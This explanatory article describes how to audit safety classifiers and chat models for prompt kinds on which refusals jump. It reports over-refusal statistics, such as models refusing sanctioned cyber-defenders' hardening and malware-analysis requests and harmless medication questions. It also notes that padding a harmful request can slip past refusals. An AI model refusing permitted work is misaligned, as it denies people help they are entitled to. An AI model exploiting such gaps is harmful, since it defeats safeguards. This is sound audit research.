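# Finding the kinds of prompt on which a safety classifier's refusals change sharply

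## What is being looked for, and why an overall refusal rate can hide it

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that scores a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe and can cause a system to block it. It works alongside a chat model, which is itself trained to decline some requests. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) write in *Safety Through Reasoning* that most production applications of language models need protection beyond that training, and that classifiers are the most common form of it. Together, the classifier and the chat model determine the system's refusal policy, which is the pattern of requests it declines and answers.

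A refusal policy is usually summarised by its refusal rate, the share of a set of prompts that the system refuses. A system with a low refusal rate may still switch abruptly from answering to refusing, or the reverse, on one particular kind of prompt, such as short questions about medication. If the set contains few such prompts, the switch barely changes the overall rate.

### From a score to a block

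OpenAI's moderation model shows how a small difference in score can change whether a prompt is allowed. For each of 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and violence, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat the results as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, so someone has to choose the threshold score above which the application acts. An example in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to connecting the model to NVIDIA's guardrail software, sets the threshold for violence at 0.5. Under that rule, a prompt that scores 0.49 passes and one that scores 0.51 does not. OpenAI also warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, so an audit of such a system can go out of date.

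Larger systems add stages. In one of its designs, Anthropic runs a probe that takes little compute on the chat model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A flag doesn't always end in a visible refusal. Anthropic says that its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models may hand a flagged request to the older Opus 4.8. It also says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

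The chat model can also refuse by itself, in its own words. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention ends the response with a machine-readable stop signal and a category such as "cyber", whereas the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that a guard's block replaces the model's reply with a fixed sentence. An auditor can therefore count the two kinds of refusal separately from stored replies, and no prompt counts as both. The distinction matters because an operator can adjust a classifier's refusals by moving its threshold, but changing what the chat model itself declines usually means changing its instructions or its training.

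### The two errors

A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Missed harm is an answer to a request that the system should refuse under its policy. Moving a classifier's boundary reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifier also blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than for earlier models, which meant more false refusals.

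An audit that counts only false refusals, or only harmful material let through, can badly misjudge a system. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, reports how often three Claude models declined to engage with biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83% of toxin sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But Sonnet 5 also declined 38% of benign sequences, more than five times the 7% that Opus 4.8 declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined no sequences in either group, so it would score perfectly in an audit of false refusals alone. Yet it allowed every toxin sequence, and its only verdict other than "allow" was on a benign sequence containing invalid letters.

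### Describing a kind of prompt

An auditor can use the question "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" as a base prompt, the original from which the auditor makes edited versions. A feature is a property of a prompt that the auditor can record or edit. Here the topic is medication, the length is nine words, the language is English and the number of alarming words is zero. Adding "without overdosing" raises the number of alarming words to one, and adding "without overdosing or poisoning my liver" instead raises it to two, but the person still wants to know the same thing.

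The refusal probability is the chance that the system refuses one given prompt. Suppose an auditor measured it for six versions of the question and got these invented figures:

| Version | No alarming word | One alarming word | Two alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short question alone | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The same question at the end of a 150-word account of a toothache | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

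A jump is a large change in refusal probability between two neighbouring values of a feature. In the short question, going from zero alarming words to one raises the probability by 0.68, which is a jump. A second alarming word raises it by only another 0.08.

The table also contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The first alarming word adds 0.68 to the short question and 0.03 to the long one, so its effect depends on length.

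A subgroup is a set of prompts that can be described by their features, such as "short prompts about medication". The screening is meant to find subgroups in which many questions behave like the top row. Jumps in the other direction matter as much. If the system refuses a harmful request at 20 words but answers it once the user has padded it to 200, that is a case of missed harm.

### What averages conceal

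An overall refusal rate is a weighted average. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of all prompts, and the system refuses it at rate *a* and everything else at rate *b*, the overall rate is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. For example, if 200 of 10,000 prompts belong to the subgroup, and the system refuses 150 of them and 50 of the other 9,800, the overall rate is 2%, but the rate is 75% inside the subgroup and about 0.5% outside it. A system that refused 2% of every kind of prompt would have the same overall rate.

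Even a very low overall refusal rate can hide a kind of prompt that is often refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's two-stage design, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one request in 2,000. That rate could come entirely from refusing half of all prompts of a kind that makes up one request in 1,000. There is no evidence that the system does this, but the overall rate cannot rule it out.

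The unevenness was deliberate with Fable 5. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Anthropic's figure that the guardrails trigger in less than five percent of sessions on average. Anthropic also wrote that it expected many false positives among people asking about biology, and accepted them because misuse there could be catastrophic. A biologist was presumably much more likely than average to be blocked, and a novelist much less likely. Anthropic says a later classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

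Benchmarks of guard models put numbers on such differences. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 items that they generated from published safety policies in eight fields. Their main score, F1, combines two quantities. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

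F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. On social media items, the models averaged a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 0.479. A single model with those values would have an F1 of 0.57. Given 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe items, it would catch 479 unsafe ones, miss 521, and wrongly flag about 204 safe ones.

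On the items drawn from Instagram's rules, F1 averaged over the guard models was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, so a single average for Instagram would describe neither category. An average can also rise while the score for one category falls. Across 23 Instagram categories, the mean F1 of LlamaGuard, Meta's series of guard models, rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its score on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

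These figures identify weak categories, but not where refusals change sharply. Kang and colleagues compared different items rather than editing one prompt step by step, so a low F1 does not show which wording changes the verdict. It also does not show whether false positives or false negatives lowered the score. Language models wrote the items, so the figures may differ for real posts.

### What is at stake for the people refused

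Concentrated refusals can obstruct legitimate work in computer security, where defenders use the vocabulary of attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, so the study treats every refusal as false. Three 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 291 times, or 12.2%. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a machine's settings against intruders), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

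The models also refused 30.5% of prompts that contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. About 118 of the 2,390 conversations contained such a word, judging from these percentages and the overall refusal rate of 12.2%. If the models had refused those conversations at the same rate as the others, the overall rate would have been 11.2%, so a near-tripling for one kind of prompt raised it by only one percentage point.

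The study may also show an interaction between stating authorization and using an alarming word. Students who stated their authorization, for instance by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for those who did not. Among prompts with an alarming word, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to about 21. By the same back-calculation, however, the 50% group contains only about ten conversations, five of them refused. If the true rate there were 30%, five or more refusals in ten would still occur about 15% of the time, so the interaction is worth following up but the evidence for it is weak.

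Campbell and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that stating authorization matters in general. When they rewrote prompts to remove the statement but keep the task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their wording suggests they rewrote only the prompts that the models had refused. If so, part of the fall may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

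The absolute refusal rates are probably too high. The study's automatic detector counted soft refusals and vague, unhelpful answers as well as flat denials. In a sample of 200 responses, it classified 50% as refusals, while three of the researchers labelling by hand classified 35%. In the company's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% "outright" refusals, which is narrower than the paper's definition. The models are also two years old, but complaints have continued. In *The safety penalty*, published in August by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in this claim.

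### Where the screening enters an audit

In a red-teaming audit, people try to make a system fail so that its operator learns of the failures before anyone exploits or is harmed by them. Most of the cost is skilled testers' time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming for its system. Kang and colleagues argue that results for individual safety rules make red-teaming more precise because they show exactly where a model fails. Screening for jumps in the refusal rate applies the same reasoning to the features of prompts. It comes after the auditor decides what the system should refuse and before manual testing begins, and it gives the testers a short list of subgroups of prompts to try first.

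The auditor first chooses a measure of refusal and the features to vary, then edits many base prompts one feature at a time and plots how each prompt's refusal probability changes. Next, the auditor compares these curves with their average, groups prompts with similar curves, describes each group by its features, and tests that description on new prompts. Because features such as topic and vocabulary tend to occur together, the auditor must also write prompts that vary them separately.

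## Choosing what to measure and which features to vary

A response curve shows how the probability of refusal changes as one feature of a base prompt varies and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. To draw one, an auditor needs a measure of refusal for the vertical axis and a feature for the horizontal axis. A poor choice of either can produce a jump that isn't in the refusal policy or hide a real one.

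### Four measures of refusal

| Measure | Access the auditor needs | Smallest change it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's continuous score | A service that returns scores, or the guard model's weights | Very small, if the scores take intermediate values |
| Classifier's yes-or-no decision | Permission to send prompts and see which ones pass | From pass to block |
| Probability of fixed refusal phrases | The chat model's weights, or an interface that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Very small |
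| Share of repeated runs judged refusals | Permission to send the same prompt many times, and a judge to label the replies | One run, or 0.125 if there are eight |

Some classifiers return a continuous score directly, as OpenAI's moderation model does. Many guard models are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe", but an auditor can often recover a score from the raw values (logits) that the model assigns to those two words. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, do this with their own guard. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* the logit for "safe" as the first word of the output, the probability of "unsafe" is

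p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The guard flags the prompt when p reaches a threshold, and Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example settings. They write that this method cannot work for Qwen3Guard, which places its verdict inside a line of structured text. But Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, converted answer-word logits into probabilities for guards including Qwen3Guard, so the method is worth trying if an auditor has the weights.

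The probability *p* depends only on the gap *u* − *s*, and it rises fastest when the gap is near 0. If the gap goes from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, *p* goes through 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so equal steps in the gap look like a jump in the middle. An auditor who also records the gap can tell whether a jump in *p* comes from the formula or from an abrupt change in the gap itself.

The user sees the yes-or-no decision, but it doesn't show how far the prompt's score was from the threshold, so a tiny rise in the score can look the same as a large one. With one decision per version of a prompt, a response curve can only stay flat or jump by 1.

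Chat models don't return a refusal score, but an auditor can compute something similar. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper on reducing false refusals, fix a set *S* of refusal phrases and add up the probabilities of the model producing each one:

P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every phrase y in S

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

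Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the phrase. If the model starts its reply with "I" 20% of the time, and follows that "I" with "cannot" 30% of the time, the phrase "I cannot" contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

This measure can show a refusal becoming more likely before the model refuses. Lu and colleagues tracked it while training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals. It reached about 10% for a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms in the early and middle phases of training. At that level, a model that always picks the most likely next word would normally still answer, so an auditor reading the replies would not notice the increase.

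The sum has two weaknesses. First, it counts some replies twice, because some phrases in the set begin with others. For example, "I'm not able to provide you with" begins with "I'm not able". If the shorter phrase has probability 0.10 and the longer one 0.06, they add 0.16 to the sum, but the chance of a reply starting with either is only 0.10. Dropping every phrase that begins with another one in the set fixes this. Second, some phrases may also start normal answers. A good answer about paracetamol, for instance, might start with "It is not recommended to", which is in the set. The sum could therefore be high on medical prompts even when the model doesn't refuse, so an auditor should read some replies on each topic before relying on it.

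With a closed chat model, an auditor usually has only the replies. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight replies to each prompt and had judge models label each one as complied, refused or deflected. The share of refusals estimates the refusal probability, but the auditor must allow for sampling error. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, needs to be above zero. At zero, all eight replies will be nearly identical, and the share again gives only a yes-or-no decision.

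Karne counts a prompt as answered if at least one of its eight replies complied. This rule suits a study of missed harm, where a single harmful reply matters, but it is a poor substitute for the refusal probability. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time and otherwise complies, the rule has a 57% chance of counting that prompt as answered.

### Saturated and continuous scores

A continuous score helps only if it takes intermediate values. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard for text and images that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. This is probably because the score comes from the verdict word. The guard has usually written its conclusion by then, which leaves little doubt about what that word will be.

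Nearly every response curve on such a guard is flat or jumps by almost 1. An auditor can still find where the verdict changes, but cannot rank the jumps by size or see which prompts barely passed. Operators also cannot tune the threshold; the guard kept about a tenth of its recall when Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items.

Running the guard several times restores only a little of the missing detail. Na drew five chains of reasoning for each item, and the verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, computes a score in one pass without reasoning. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and its scores were spread out enough that the threshold could still be adjusted. But Na tested only one reasoning guard, so others may not saturate.

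FlexGuard may be an exception. It also reasons before it scores, but then writes a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between two words. The scale has five severity tiers, each about 20 points wide: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Operators choose the threshold. Ding and colleagues suggest 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, so a prompt that scores 30 fails the strict setting and passes the moderate one. An auditor who stores the scores can work out the decisions at every threshold without rerunning the prompts.

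Ding and colleagues tested this on FlexBench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies, with human annotators checking the severity of each. They chose a separate threshold for each level of strictness. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 0.83 under strict enforcement to 0.67 under loose enforcement, while FlexGuard's stayed between 0.78 and 0.84. FlexGuard's developers built the benchmark themselves, and it contains only English.

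FlexGuard's training may have introduced a jump in its scores. A language model graded each training example from 0 to 100. Ding and colleagues then rescaled the grades to between 0 and 40 for examples already labelled "safe" and to between 40 and 100 for those labelled "unsafe". A grade of 50 became 20 with a "safe" label and 70 with an "unsafe" one, so two similar prompts with different labels could end up 50 points apart. If many response curves jump across 40, this rescaling is a possible cause.

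The grading instructions also list trigger words for violence, including "poison". If the paracetamol question scores higher once it mentions "poisoning my liver", the instructions may be part of the reason. Ding and colleagues ran FlexGuard with random sampling, so the same prompt can receive different scores. An auditor who uses their settings should average several scores for each prompt.

### Partial refusals and blocked prompts

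A reply can refuse and help at the same time. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, describe one that declined to reproduce a long excerpt from a book and offered a summary instead. They sorted replies into six types:

- compliance
- refusal
- a request for clarification
- safe help, meaning a limited or alternative answer
- explicit deference to higher-priority instructions
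- treating quoted text as material to analyse and not as commands

A language model judge labelled the replies, using three versions of its instructions. If a reply refuses and then provides the requested content anyway, one version requires the label "refusal", because it ranks refusal above compliance, while another requires "compliance". A human rater also labelled 105 replies. The judge agreed on 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. It labelled 15 of the other 22 as compliance, 6 as refusal and 1 as clarification.

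Whether a jump appears can depend on how the auditor counts partial refusals. Suppose a system answers the plain paracetamol question in full but gives only a helpline number and advice to read the leaflet when the question includes the word "overdosing". The response curve jumps if partial help counts as a refusal and stays flat if only an outright refusal does. Auditors have to fix the rule before seeing the curves, because otherwise they could pick whichever result is more striking. Storing the detailed label for every reply also lets them repeat the analysis under the other rule and report both results.

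Auditors should record classifier blocks separately from the chat model's own refusals. A block hides what the chat model would have done, so mixing the two kinds of refusal, or ignoring one, can mislead an auditor. Gupta and Tanwisuth separately recorded the empty replies returned when a provider blocked a request, and excluded them from their scoring.

For example, suppose a classifier blocks 20 of 100 prompts and the chat model refuses 16 of the 80 that reach it. The chat model's refusal rate is 20%, and the whole system's is 36%. The auditor then adds an alarming word to every prompt. The classifier now blocks 60, and the chat model refuses 8 of the remaining 40. The chat model's rate is still 20%, but the system's has risen to 68%. An auditor who looked only at the chat model's replies would see no change, and one who looked only at the system's rate couldn't tell that the classifier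 caused the rise. The 40 prompts that got through may also be milder than the 60 that didn't, so the steady 20% doesn't prove that the word had no effect on the chat model.

### Telling strictness from poor discrimination

A subgroup can have many false refusals for two reasons. The system may judge the whole subgroup more strictly and refuse more of its harmful and harmless prompts alike. Or it may be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in that subgroup. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of harmful prompts that the system refuses and *F* the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

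d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d′, is higher when refusals separate harmful from harmless prompts better. The criterion, c, is lower when the system is more ready to refuse. These figures are invented:

| Prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Short prompts about medication | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
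| Short prompts about computer security | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The false refusal rate is 31% in both subgroups, but they need different repairs. On medication, the system discriminates as well as it does elsewhere but is stricter. If the operator relaxes the criterion there to zero, the system will again refuse 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones. On computer security, relaxing the criterion enough to cut false refusals to 16% would also cut refusals of harmful prompts to about 50%. To improve both rates there, the operator needs a system that discriminates better.

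To calculate d′ and c for a subgroup, the auditor needs enough harmful and harmless prompts from it. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth replace each share of prompts refused with (refusals + 0.5) / (prompts + 1). If a system refuses all 8 harmful prompts, the corrected share is 0.944 and its z is 1.6. If it refuses all 80, the share is 0.994 and z is 2.5. A subgroup can therefore seem to have a lower d′ only because it is small, so an auditor should compare subgroups with similar numbers of prompts.

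Gupta and Tanwisuth used d′ and c to study how a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a chat model, changes refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harm or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail, with three wordings for each level. For each model, they used the same requests under every system prompt. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from two public test sets, and three proprietary models received a small sample.

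The system prompts mainly changed how ready the models were to refuse. The average c fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but left d′ almost unchanged, at 2.36 and 2.41.

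The priorities also had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 under the answer-first prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model not to answer without sufficient evidence. This difference of 0.21 is not directly comparable to the 0.25 difference in c, because lowering c by 0.25 raises both z(H) and z(F) by 0.25, whereas changing d′ by 0.21 at a constant c moves each by only about 0.1. The direction of the difference in d′ also varied from model to model.

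The evidence for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is weaker because each was scored on only 28 to 30 requests. The averages also cover whole test sets, so a system prompt might still worsen discrimination on one topic. An auditor should run every version of a base prompt under the same system prompt, since a different one can shift the whole curve.

### Turning text into features

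Methods for drawing response curves come from work on tabular data, where age or income has its own column and a program can change one cell. A prompt has no columns, so an auditor has to tag features in existing prompts or add features by editing the prompts.

Tagging means recording a property that a prompt already has. A program can count words exactly, but topic and severity require judgement. For FlexBench, a language model proposed a category and a severity for each item, and human annotators checked them. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts.

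Wrong tags make subgroups look more alike than they are. Suppose a system refuses 75% of one kind of prompt and 5% of another, and an auditor mistakes 15% of each kind for the other. If the two groups are the same size, their measured refusal rates are about 65% and 16%, and the gap shrinks from 70 points to 49.

To get a response curve, an auditor edits one feature of a base prompt to make several versions, and plots that feature on the horizontal axis. Comparing prompts with different tags isn't enough, because they usually differ in other ways too. The tags instead describe the base prompt, so that the auditor can later say on which kinds of prompt refusals change sharply.

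Length, severity and the number of alarming words are ordered features, so an auditor can locate a jump in the refusal probability between two adjacent values. If the probability falls from 0.8 at 20 words to 0.1 at 200 words, the auditor needs versions of the prompt at lengths in between to tell a steady decline from a sudden drop. Severity has no unit, so the step from low to moderate may be larger or smaller than the step from moderate to high.

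Severity also changes the right response, so a refusal policy should switch from answering to refusing somewhere between a benign request and an extreme one. Under FlexBench's strict setting, the switch should come between benign and low severity, and under its loose setting, between moderate and high. An auditor who varies severity is therefore checking whether the switch happens at the wrong level. Adding length or an alarming word doesn't change the right response if the request stays the same, so any jump in refusals is a fault. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming word but only asks how to stop a program.

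Language and topic have no natural order. If an auditor plots English, Hindi and Chinese in that order, a change between Hindi and Chinese looks like a jump between neighbours, but another order would put English between them. Comparing each translation with the original prompt makes more sense. The auditor could also compare every pair, but six languages make 15 pairs, which creates more chances of a false alarm.

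The language of a prompt can make a large difference to how well a guard model performs. Wang and Li report that the guard model NemoGuard-8B had an F1 score of 0.756 on the English prompts in the ToxicChat test set and 0.510 on the Chinese version. These scores don't show whether the model flagged too much or too little in Chinese, but a response curve for each prompt would.

Topic is hard to edit, because replacing paracetamol with bleach in a prompt changes the request itself. It usually works better for the auditor to tag each base prompt with its topic and vary length, wording or language within each topic.

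### Checking the edits

Karne's study shows how to check a feature of wording that has ordered levels. The feature is explicitness, or how plainly a request states its aim, and its levels are indirect, direct and blunt. Karne kept each of 647 harmful requests at its original level and had a language model write the other two versions. Two judge models then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and were in the right order. Two human annotators confirmed both points on a sample, but they separated direct from blunt less consistently, so a jump in refusals between those two levels would be harder to interpret than one between indirect and direct.

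For edits in general, an auditor should check the following:

- **The request.** Readers who don't know the purpose of the test should agree that the versions ask for the same thing, unless the feature is severity or topic.
- **The feature.** The same readers should be able to put the versions in the intended order, or name the intended value if the feature is unordered.
- **The other features.** The auditor should measure them again after each edit. Adding "without overdosing or poisoning my liver" to the paracetamol question also makes it six words longer. A control version with a harmless addition of the same length, such as "with or without a meal beforehand", shows how much the extra words matter by themselves.
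- **The rewriting.** A paraphrase that leaves the feature unchanged shows how far the refusal probability moves when only the phrasing differs. A jump no larger than that says little about the feature.
- **The setting.** The model version, system prompt and sampling settings should be the same for every version.

Editing can also remove some base prompts from the test. Karne's rewriting model refused to rewrite requests in the most sensitive categories, and the study left those requests out. An auditor should report such gaps, because missed harm could be most serious in those categories.

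## Drawing a response curve for each prompt and comparing it with the average

Once an auditor has chosen a measure of refusal and checked the edits, drawing the curves takes six steps:

1. Take one base prompt and fix a grid, which is the list of values the feature will take, such as zero, one, two, three and four alarming words.
2. Write one version of the prompt for each value and keep everything else the same.
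3. Send each version to the system and record its refusal probability, either from a score or from repeated runs.
4. Plot the probabilities against the values and join the points. The result is that prompt's response curve.
5. Repeat this for every other base prompt, with the same grid.
6. At each value, take the mean over all the prompts. These means form the average curve.

With 100 base prompts, five values of the feature and eight runs of each version, the auditor needs 4,000 runs. If the classifier always returns the same score for the same text, one run of each version is enough, which makes 500. For an unordered feature such as language, a bar for each value is better than a line connecting them.

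### The average curve and the individual curves

The average curve came first. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed it as a way of seeing what a complicated prediction model does with one of its inputs. Let f(z, c) be the refusal probability of a prompt whose feature has the value z, with c standing for everything else about the prompt. The partial dependence function is the expected value of f when z stays fixed and c varies as it does across all prompts:

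F(z) = E[f(z, c)] = ∫ f(z, c) p(c) dc

Here p(c) is the distribution of c. The auditor has only N base prompts, so the estimate is a mean over those:

F̂(z) = (1/N) × [f(z, c₁) + f(z, c₂) + … + f(z, c_N)]

A plot of F̂ is a partial dependence plot (PDP). Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, left out the averaging and plotted a separate curve for each observation:

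f⁽ⁱ⁾(z) = f(z, cᵢ)

They called these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Some software uses the term "ceteris paribus curve" for a single ICE curve, as does *midr* (2025), which describes a package for the statistical language R. The mean of the N individual curves is exactly the PDP, so an auditor who has computed the PDP already has the individual curves and can plot them without further queries.

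Every point on the average curve uses the same set of prompts, edited to have the feature value at that point. Friedman also considered averaging over different prompts at each value, but pointed out that this mixes the feature's effect with the effects of other features that tend to occur with it. Editing the same prompts avoids that problem, although real users may rarely write some of the edited versions.

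Goldstein and colleagues drew their curves from models fitted to data. They distinguished between learning what the model will predict and learning about the process that produced the data, which is harder because the model may have got that process wrong. Auditors have the easier task because the system itself is what they are studying, so it doesn't matter whether a real jump in refusal probability reflects anything about harm in the world. They still have to rule out noise, since *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that individual curves can differ because of noise or limited data.

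### A flat average over steep curves

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation in which the average curve misses a strong effect completely. They generated 1,000 observations from this formula:

Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ × 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

The three X variables are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The term 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if X₃ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. When X₃ is negative, Y falls by 5 for each unit increase in X₂. When X₃ is at least zero, Y rises by 5 instead, because −5 + 10 = 5. Y therefore falls or rises by 10 as X₂ goes from −1 to 1.

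They then fitted a model made of many small decision trees and plotted its average prediction against X₂. The curve was nearly flat, since about half the observations had a slope of −5 and the other half +5. The effect was obvious in the individual curves, each of which rose or fell in a nearly straight line.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same thing in data from a clinical trial. They modelled the depression scores of 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the model predicted the same outcome under both treatments, but switching an individual patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points. That range is almost 20% as wide as the range of observed scores. The flat average was therefore a poor summary of the model's predictions, although those predictions don't prove that real patients differ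 this much.

The average fully describes the feature's effect only in special cases. If f(z, c) = g(z) + h(c), the feature has the same effect on every prompt, and the curves are parallel. If f(z, c) = g(z) × h(c), the curves differ in height but have the same proportions. For example, if one curve goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0.4 to 0.8, the average correctly shows a doubling.

Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* recommends the average when a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other inputs, and suggests plotting a few randomly chosen individual curves as a check. A few curves are not enough for an auditor looking for small subgroups. If 2% of the prompts behave differently, a random sample of ten curves has about an 82% chance of including none of them.

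### An example with medication prompts

Suppose an auditor has 100 harmless base prompts, 20 of them about medication, and adds up to four alarming words to each. These refusal probabilities are invented:

| Prompts | 0 words | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 about medication | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 80 about other topics | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
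| Average of all 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two averages are 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.25.

Alarming wording is a realistic feature to vary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that appending one alarming word unrelated to the request raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points in all eight chat models they tested, although the requests were harmful ones.

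The average refusal probability is 0.25, but no individual prompt has that probability. An auditor who saw only the average would probably conclude that the system is mildly sensitive to alarming words in general. The average would be the same if all 100 prompts had gone from 0.05 to 0.25, but the operator would then have a different problem to fix.

Subtracting the average from each curve makes the split obvious. Up to two words, every difference is zero. From three words on, the medication prompts are 0.60 above the average and the others are 0.15 below it. In this example the auditor already knows that topic separates the two sets of curves, but with real prompts someone has to find out what separates them.

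The average also depends on which base prompts the auditor collected. If 50 of the 100 had been about medication, the average would have risen to 0.475. If only two had been, it would have reached 0.115, and the rise would have been easy to dismiss. The curve for each prompt would be the same in all three cases. This is a good reason to choose the mix of base prompts deliberately and to be careful when comparing average curves from audits that used different prompts.

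### Jumps that happen at different values

An average can hide jumps even when every prompt has one. Another invented example has ten prompts and a feature with levels from 0 to 10. The first prompt's refusal probability jumps from 0 to 1 at level 1, the second prompt's at level 2, and so on up to the tenth. The average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, by 0.1 at each level, so it doesn't show that the system always answers a given prompt below a certain level and always refuses it from that level on.

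A classifier with a fixed threshold can easily produce this pattern. Suppose it blocks any prompt that scores 0.50 or more, and each alarming word adds 0.05 to the score. A prompt that starts at 0.45 reaches the threshold after one word, one that starts at 0.40 after two, and one that starts at 0.35 after three. If the auditor records only whether each prompt passed, the curves jump at different places, even though each word has the same effect on every prompt's score. Recording the scores instead would produce parallel straight lines.

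Averaging can also hide sudden changes in learning curves. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each went suddenly from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different points in a series of 100 blocks of trials. The average accuracy rose gradually, although no individual learner improved that way. When Smith and Ell lined up the learners at the block where each one reached a set standard, the average showed the sudden rise. Real people learning a simple rule also improved abruptly. In one experiment, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points between two successive blocks of six trials.

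An auditor can line up response curves in the same way, shifting each one so that its largest step comes at the same place, and then average them. But Smith and Ell warn that lining curves up can exaggerate a step. By definition, the block just before a learner reaches the standard can't contain a score that meets it, so scores there may be too low. Noisy response curves have a similar problem. Suppose a prompt's true refusal probability is 0.5 at all five values of a feature, and the auditor runs each version eight times. By chance alone, the largest upward step between neighbouring values will average about 0.25. Lining up many such curves at their largest steps would produce a convincing jump in the average, even though no prompt's refusal probability changes.

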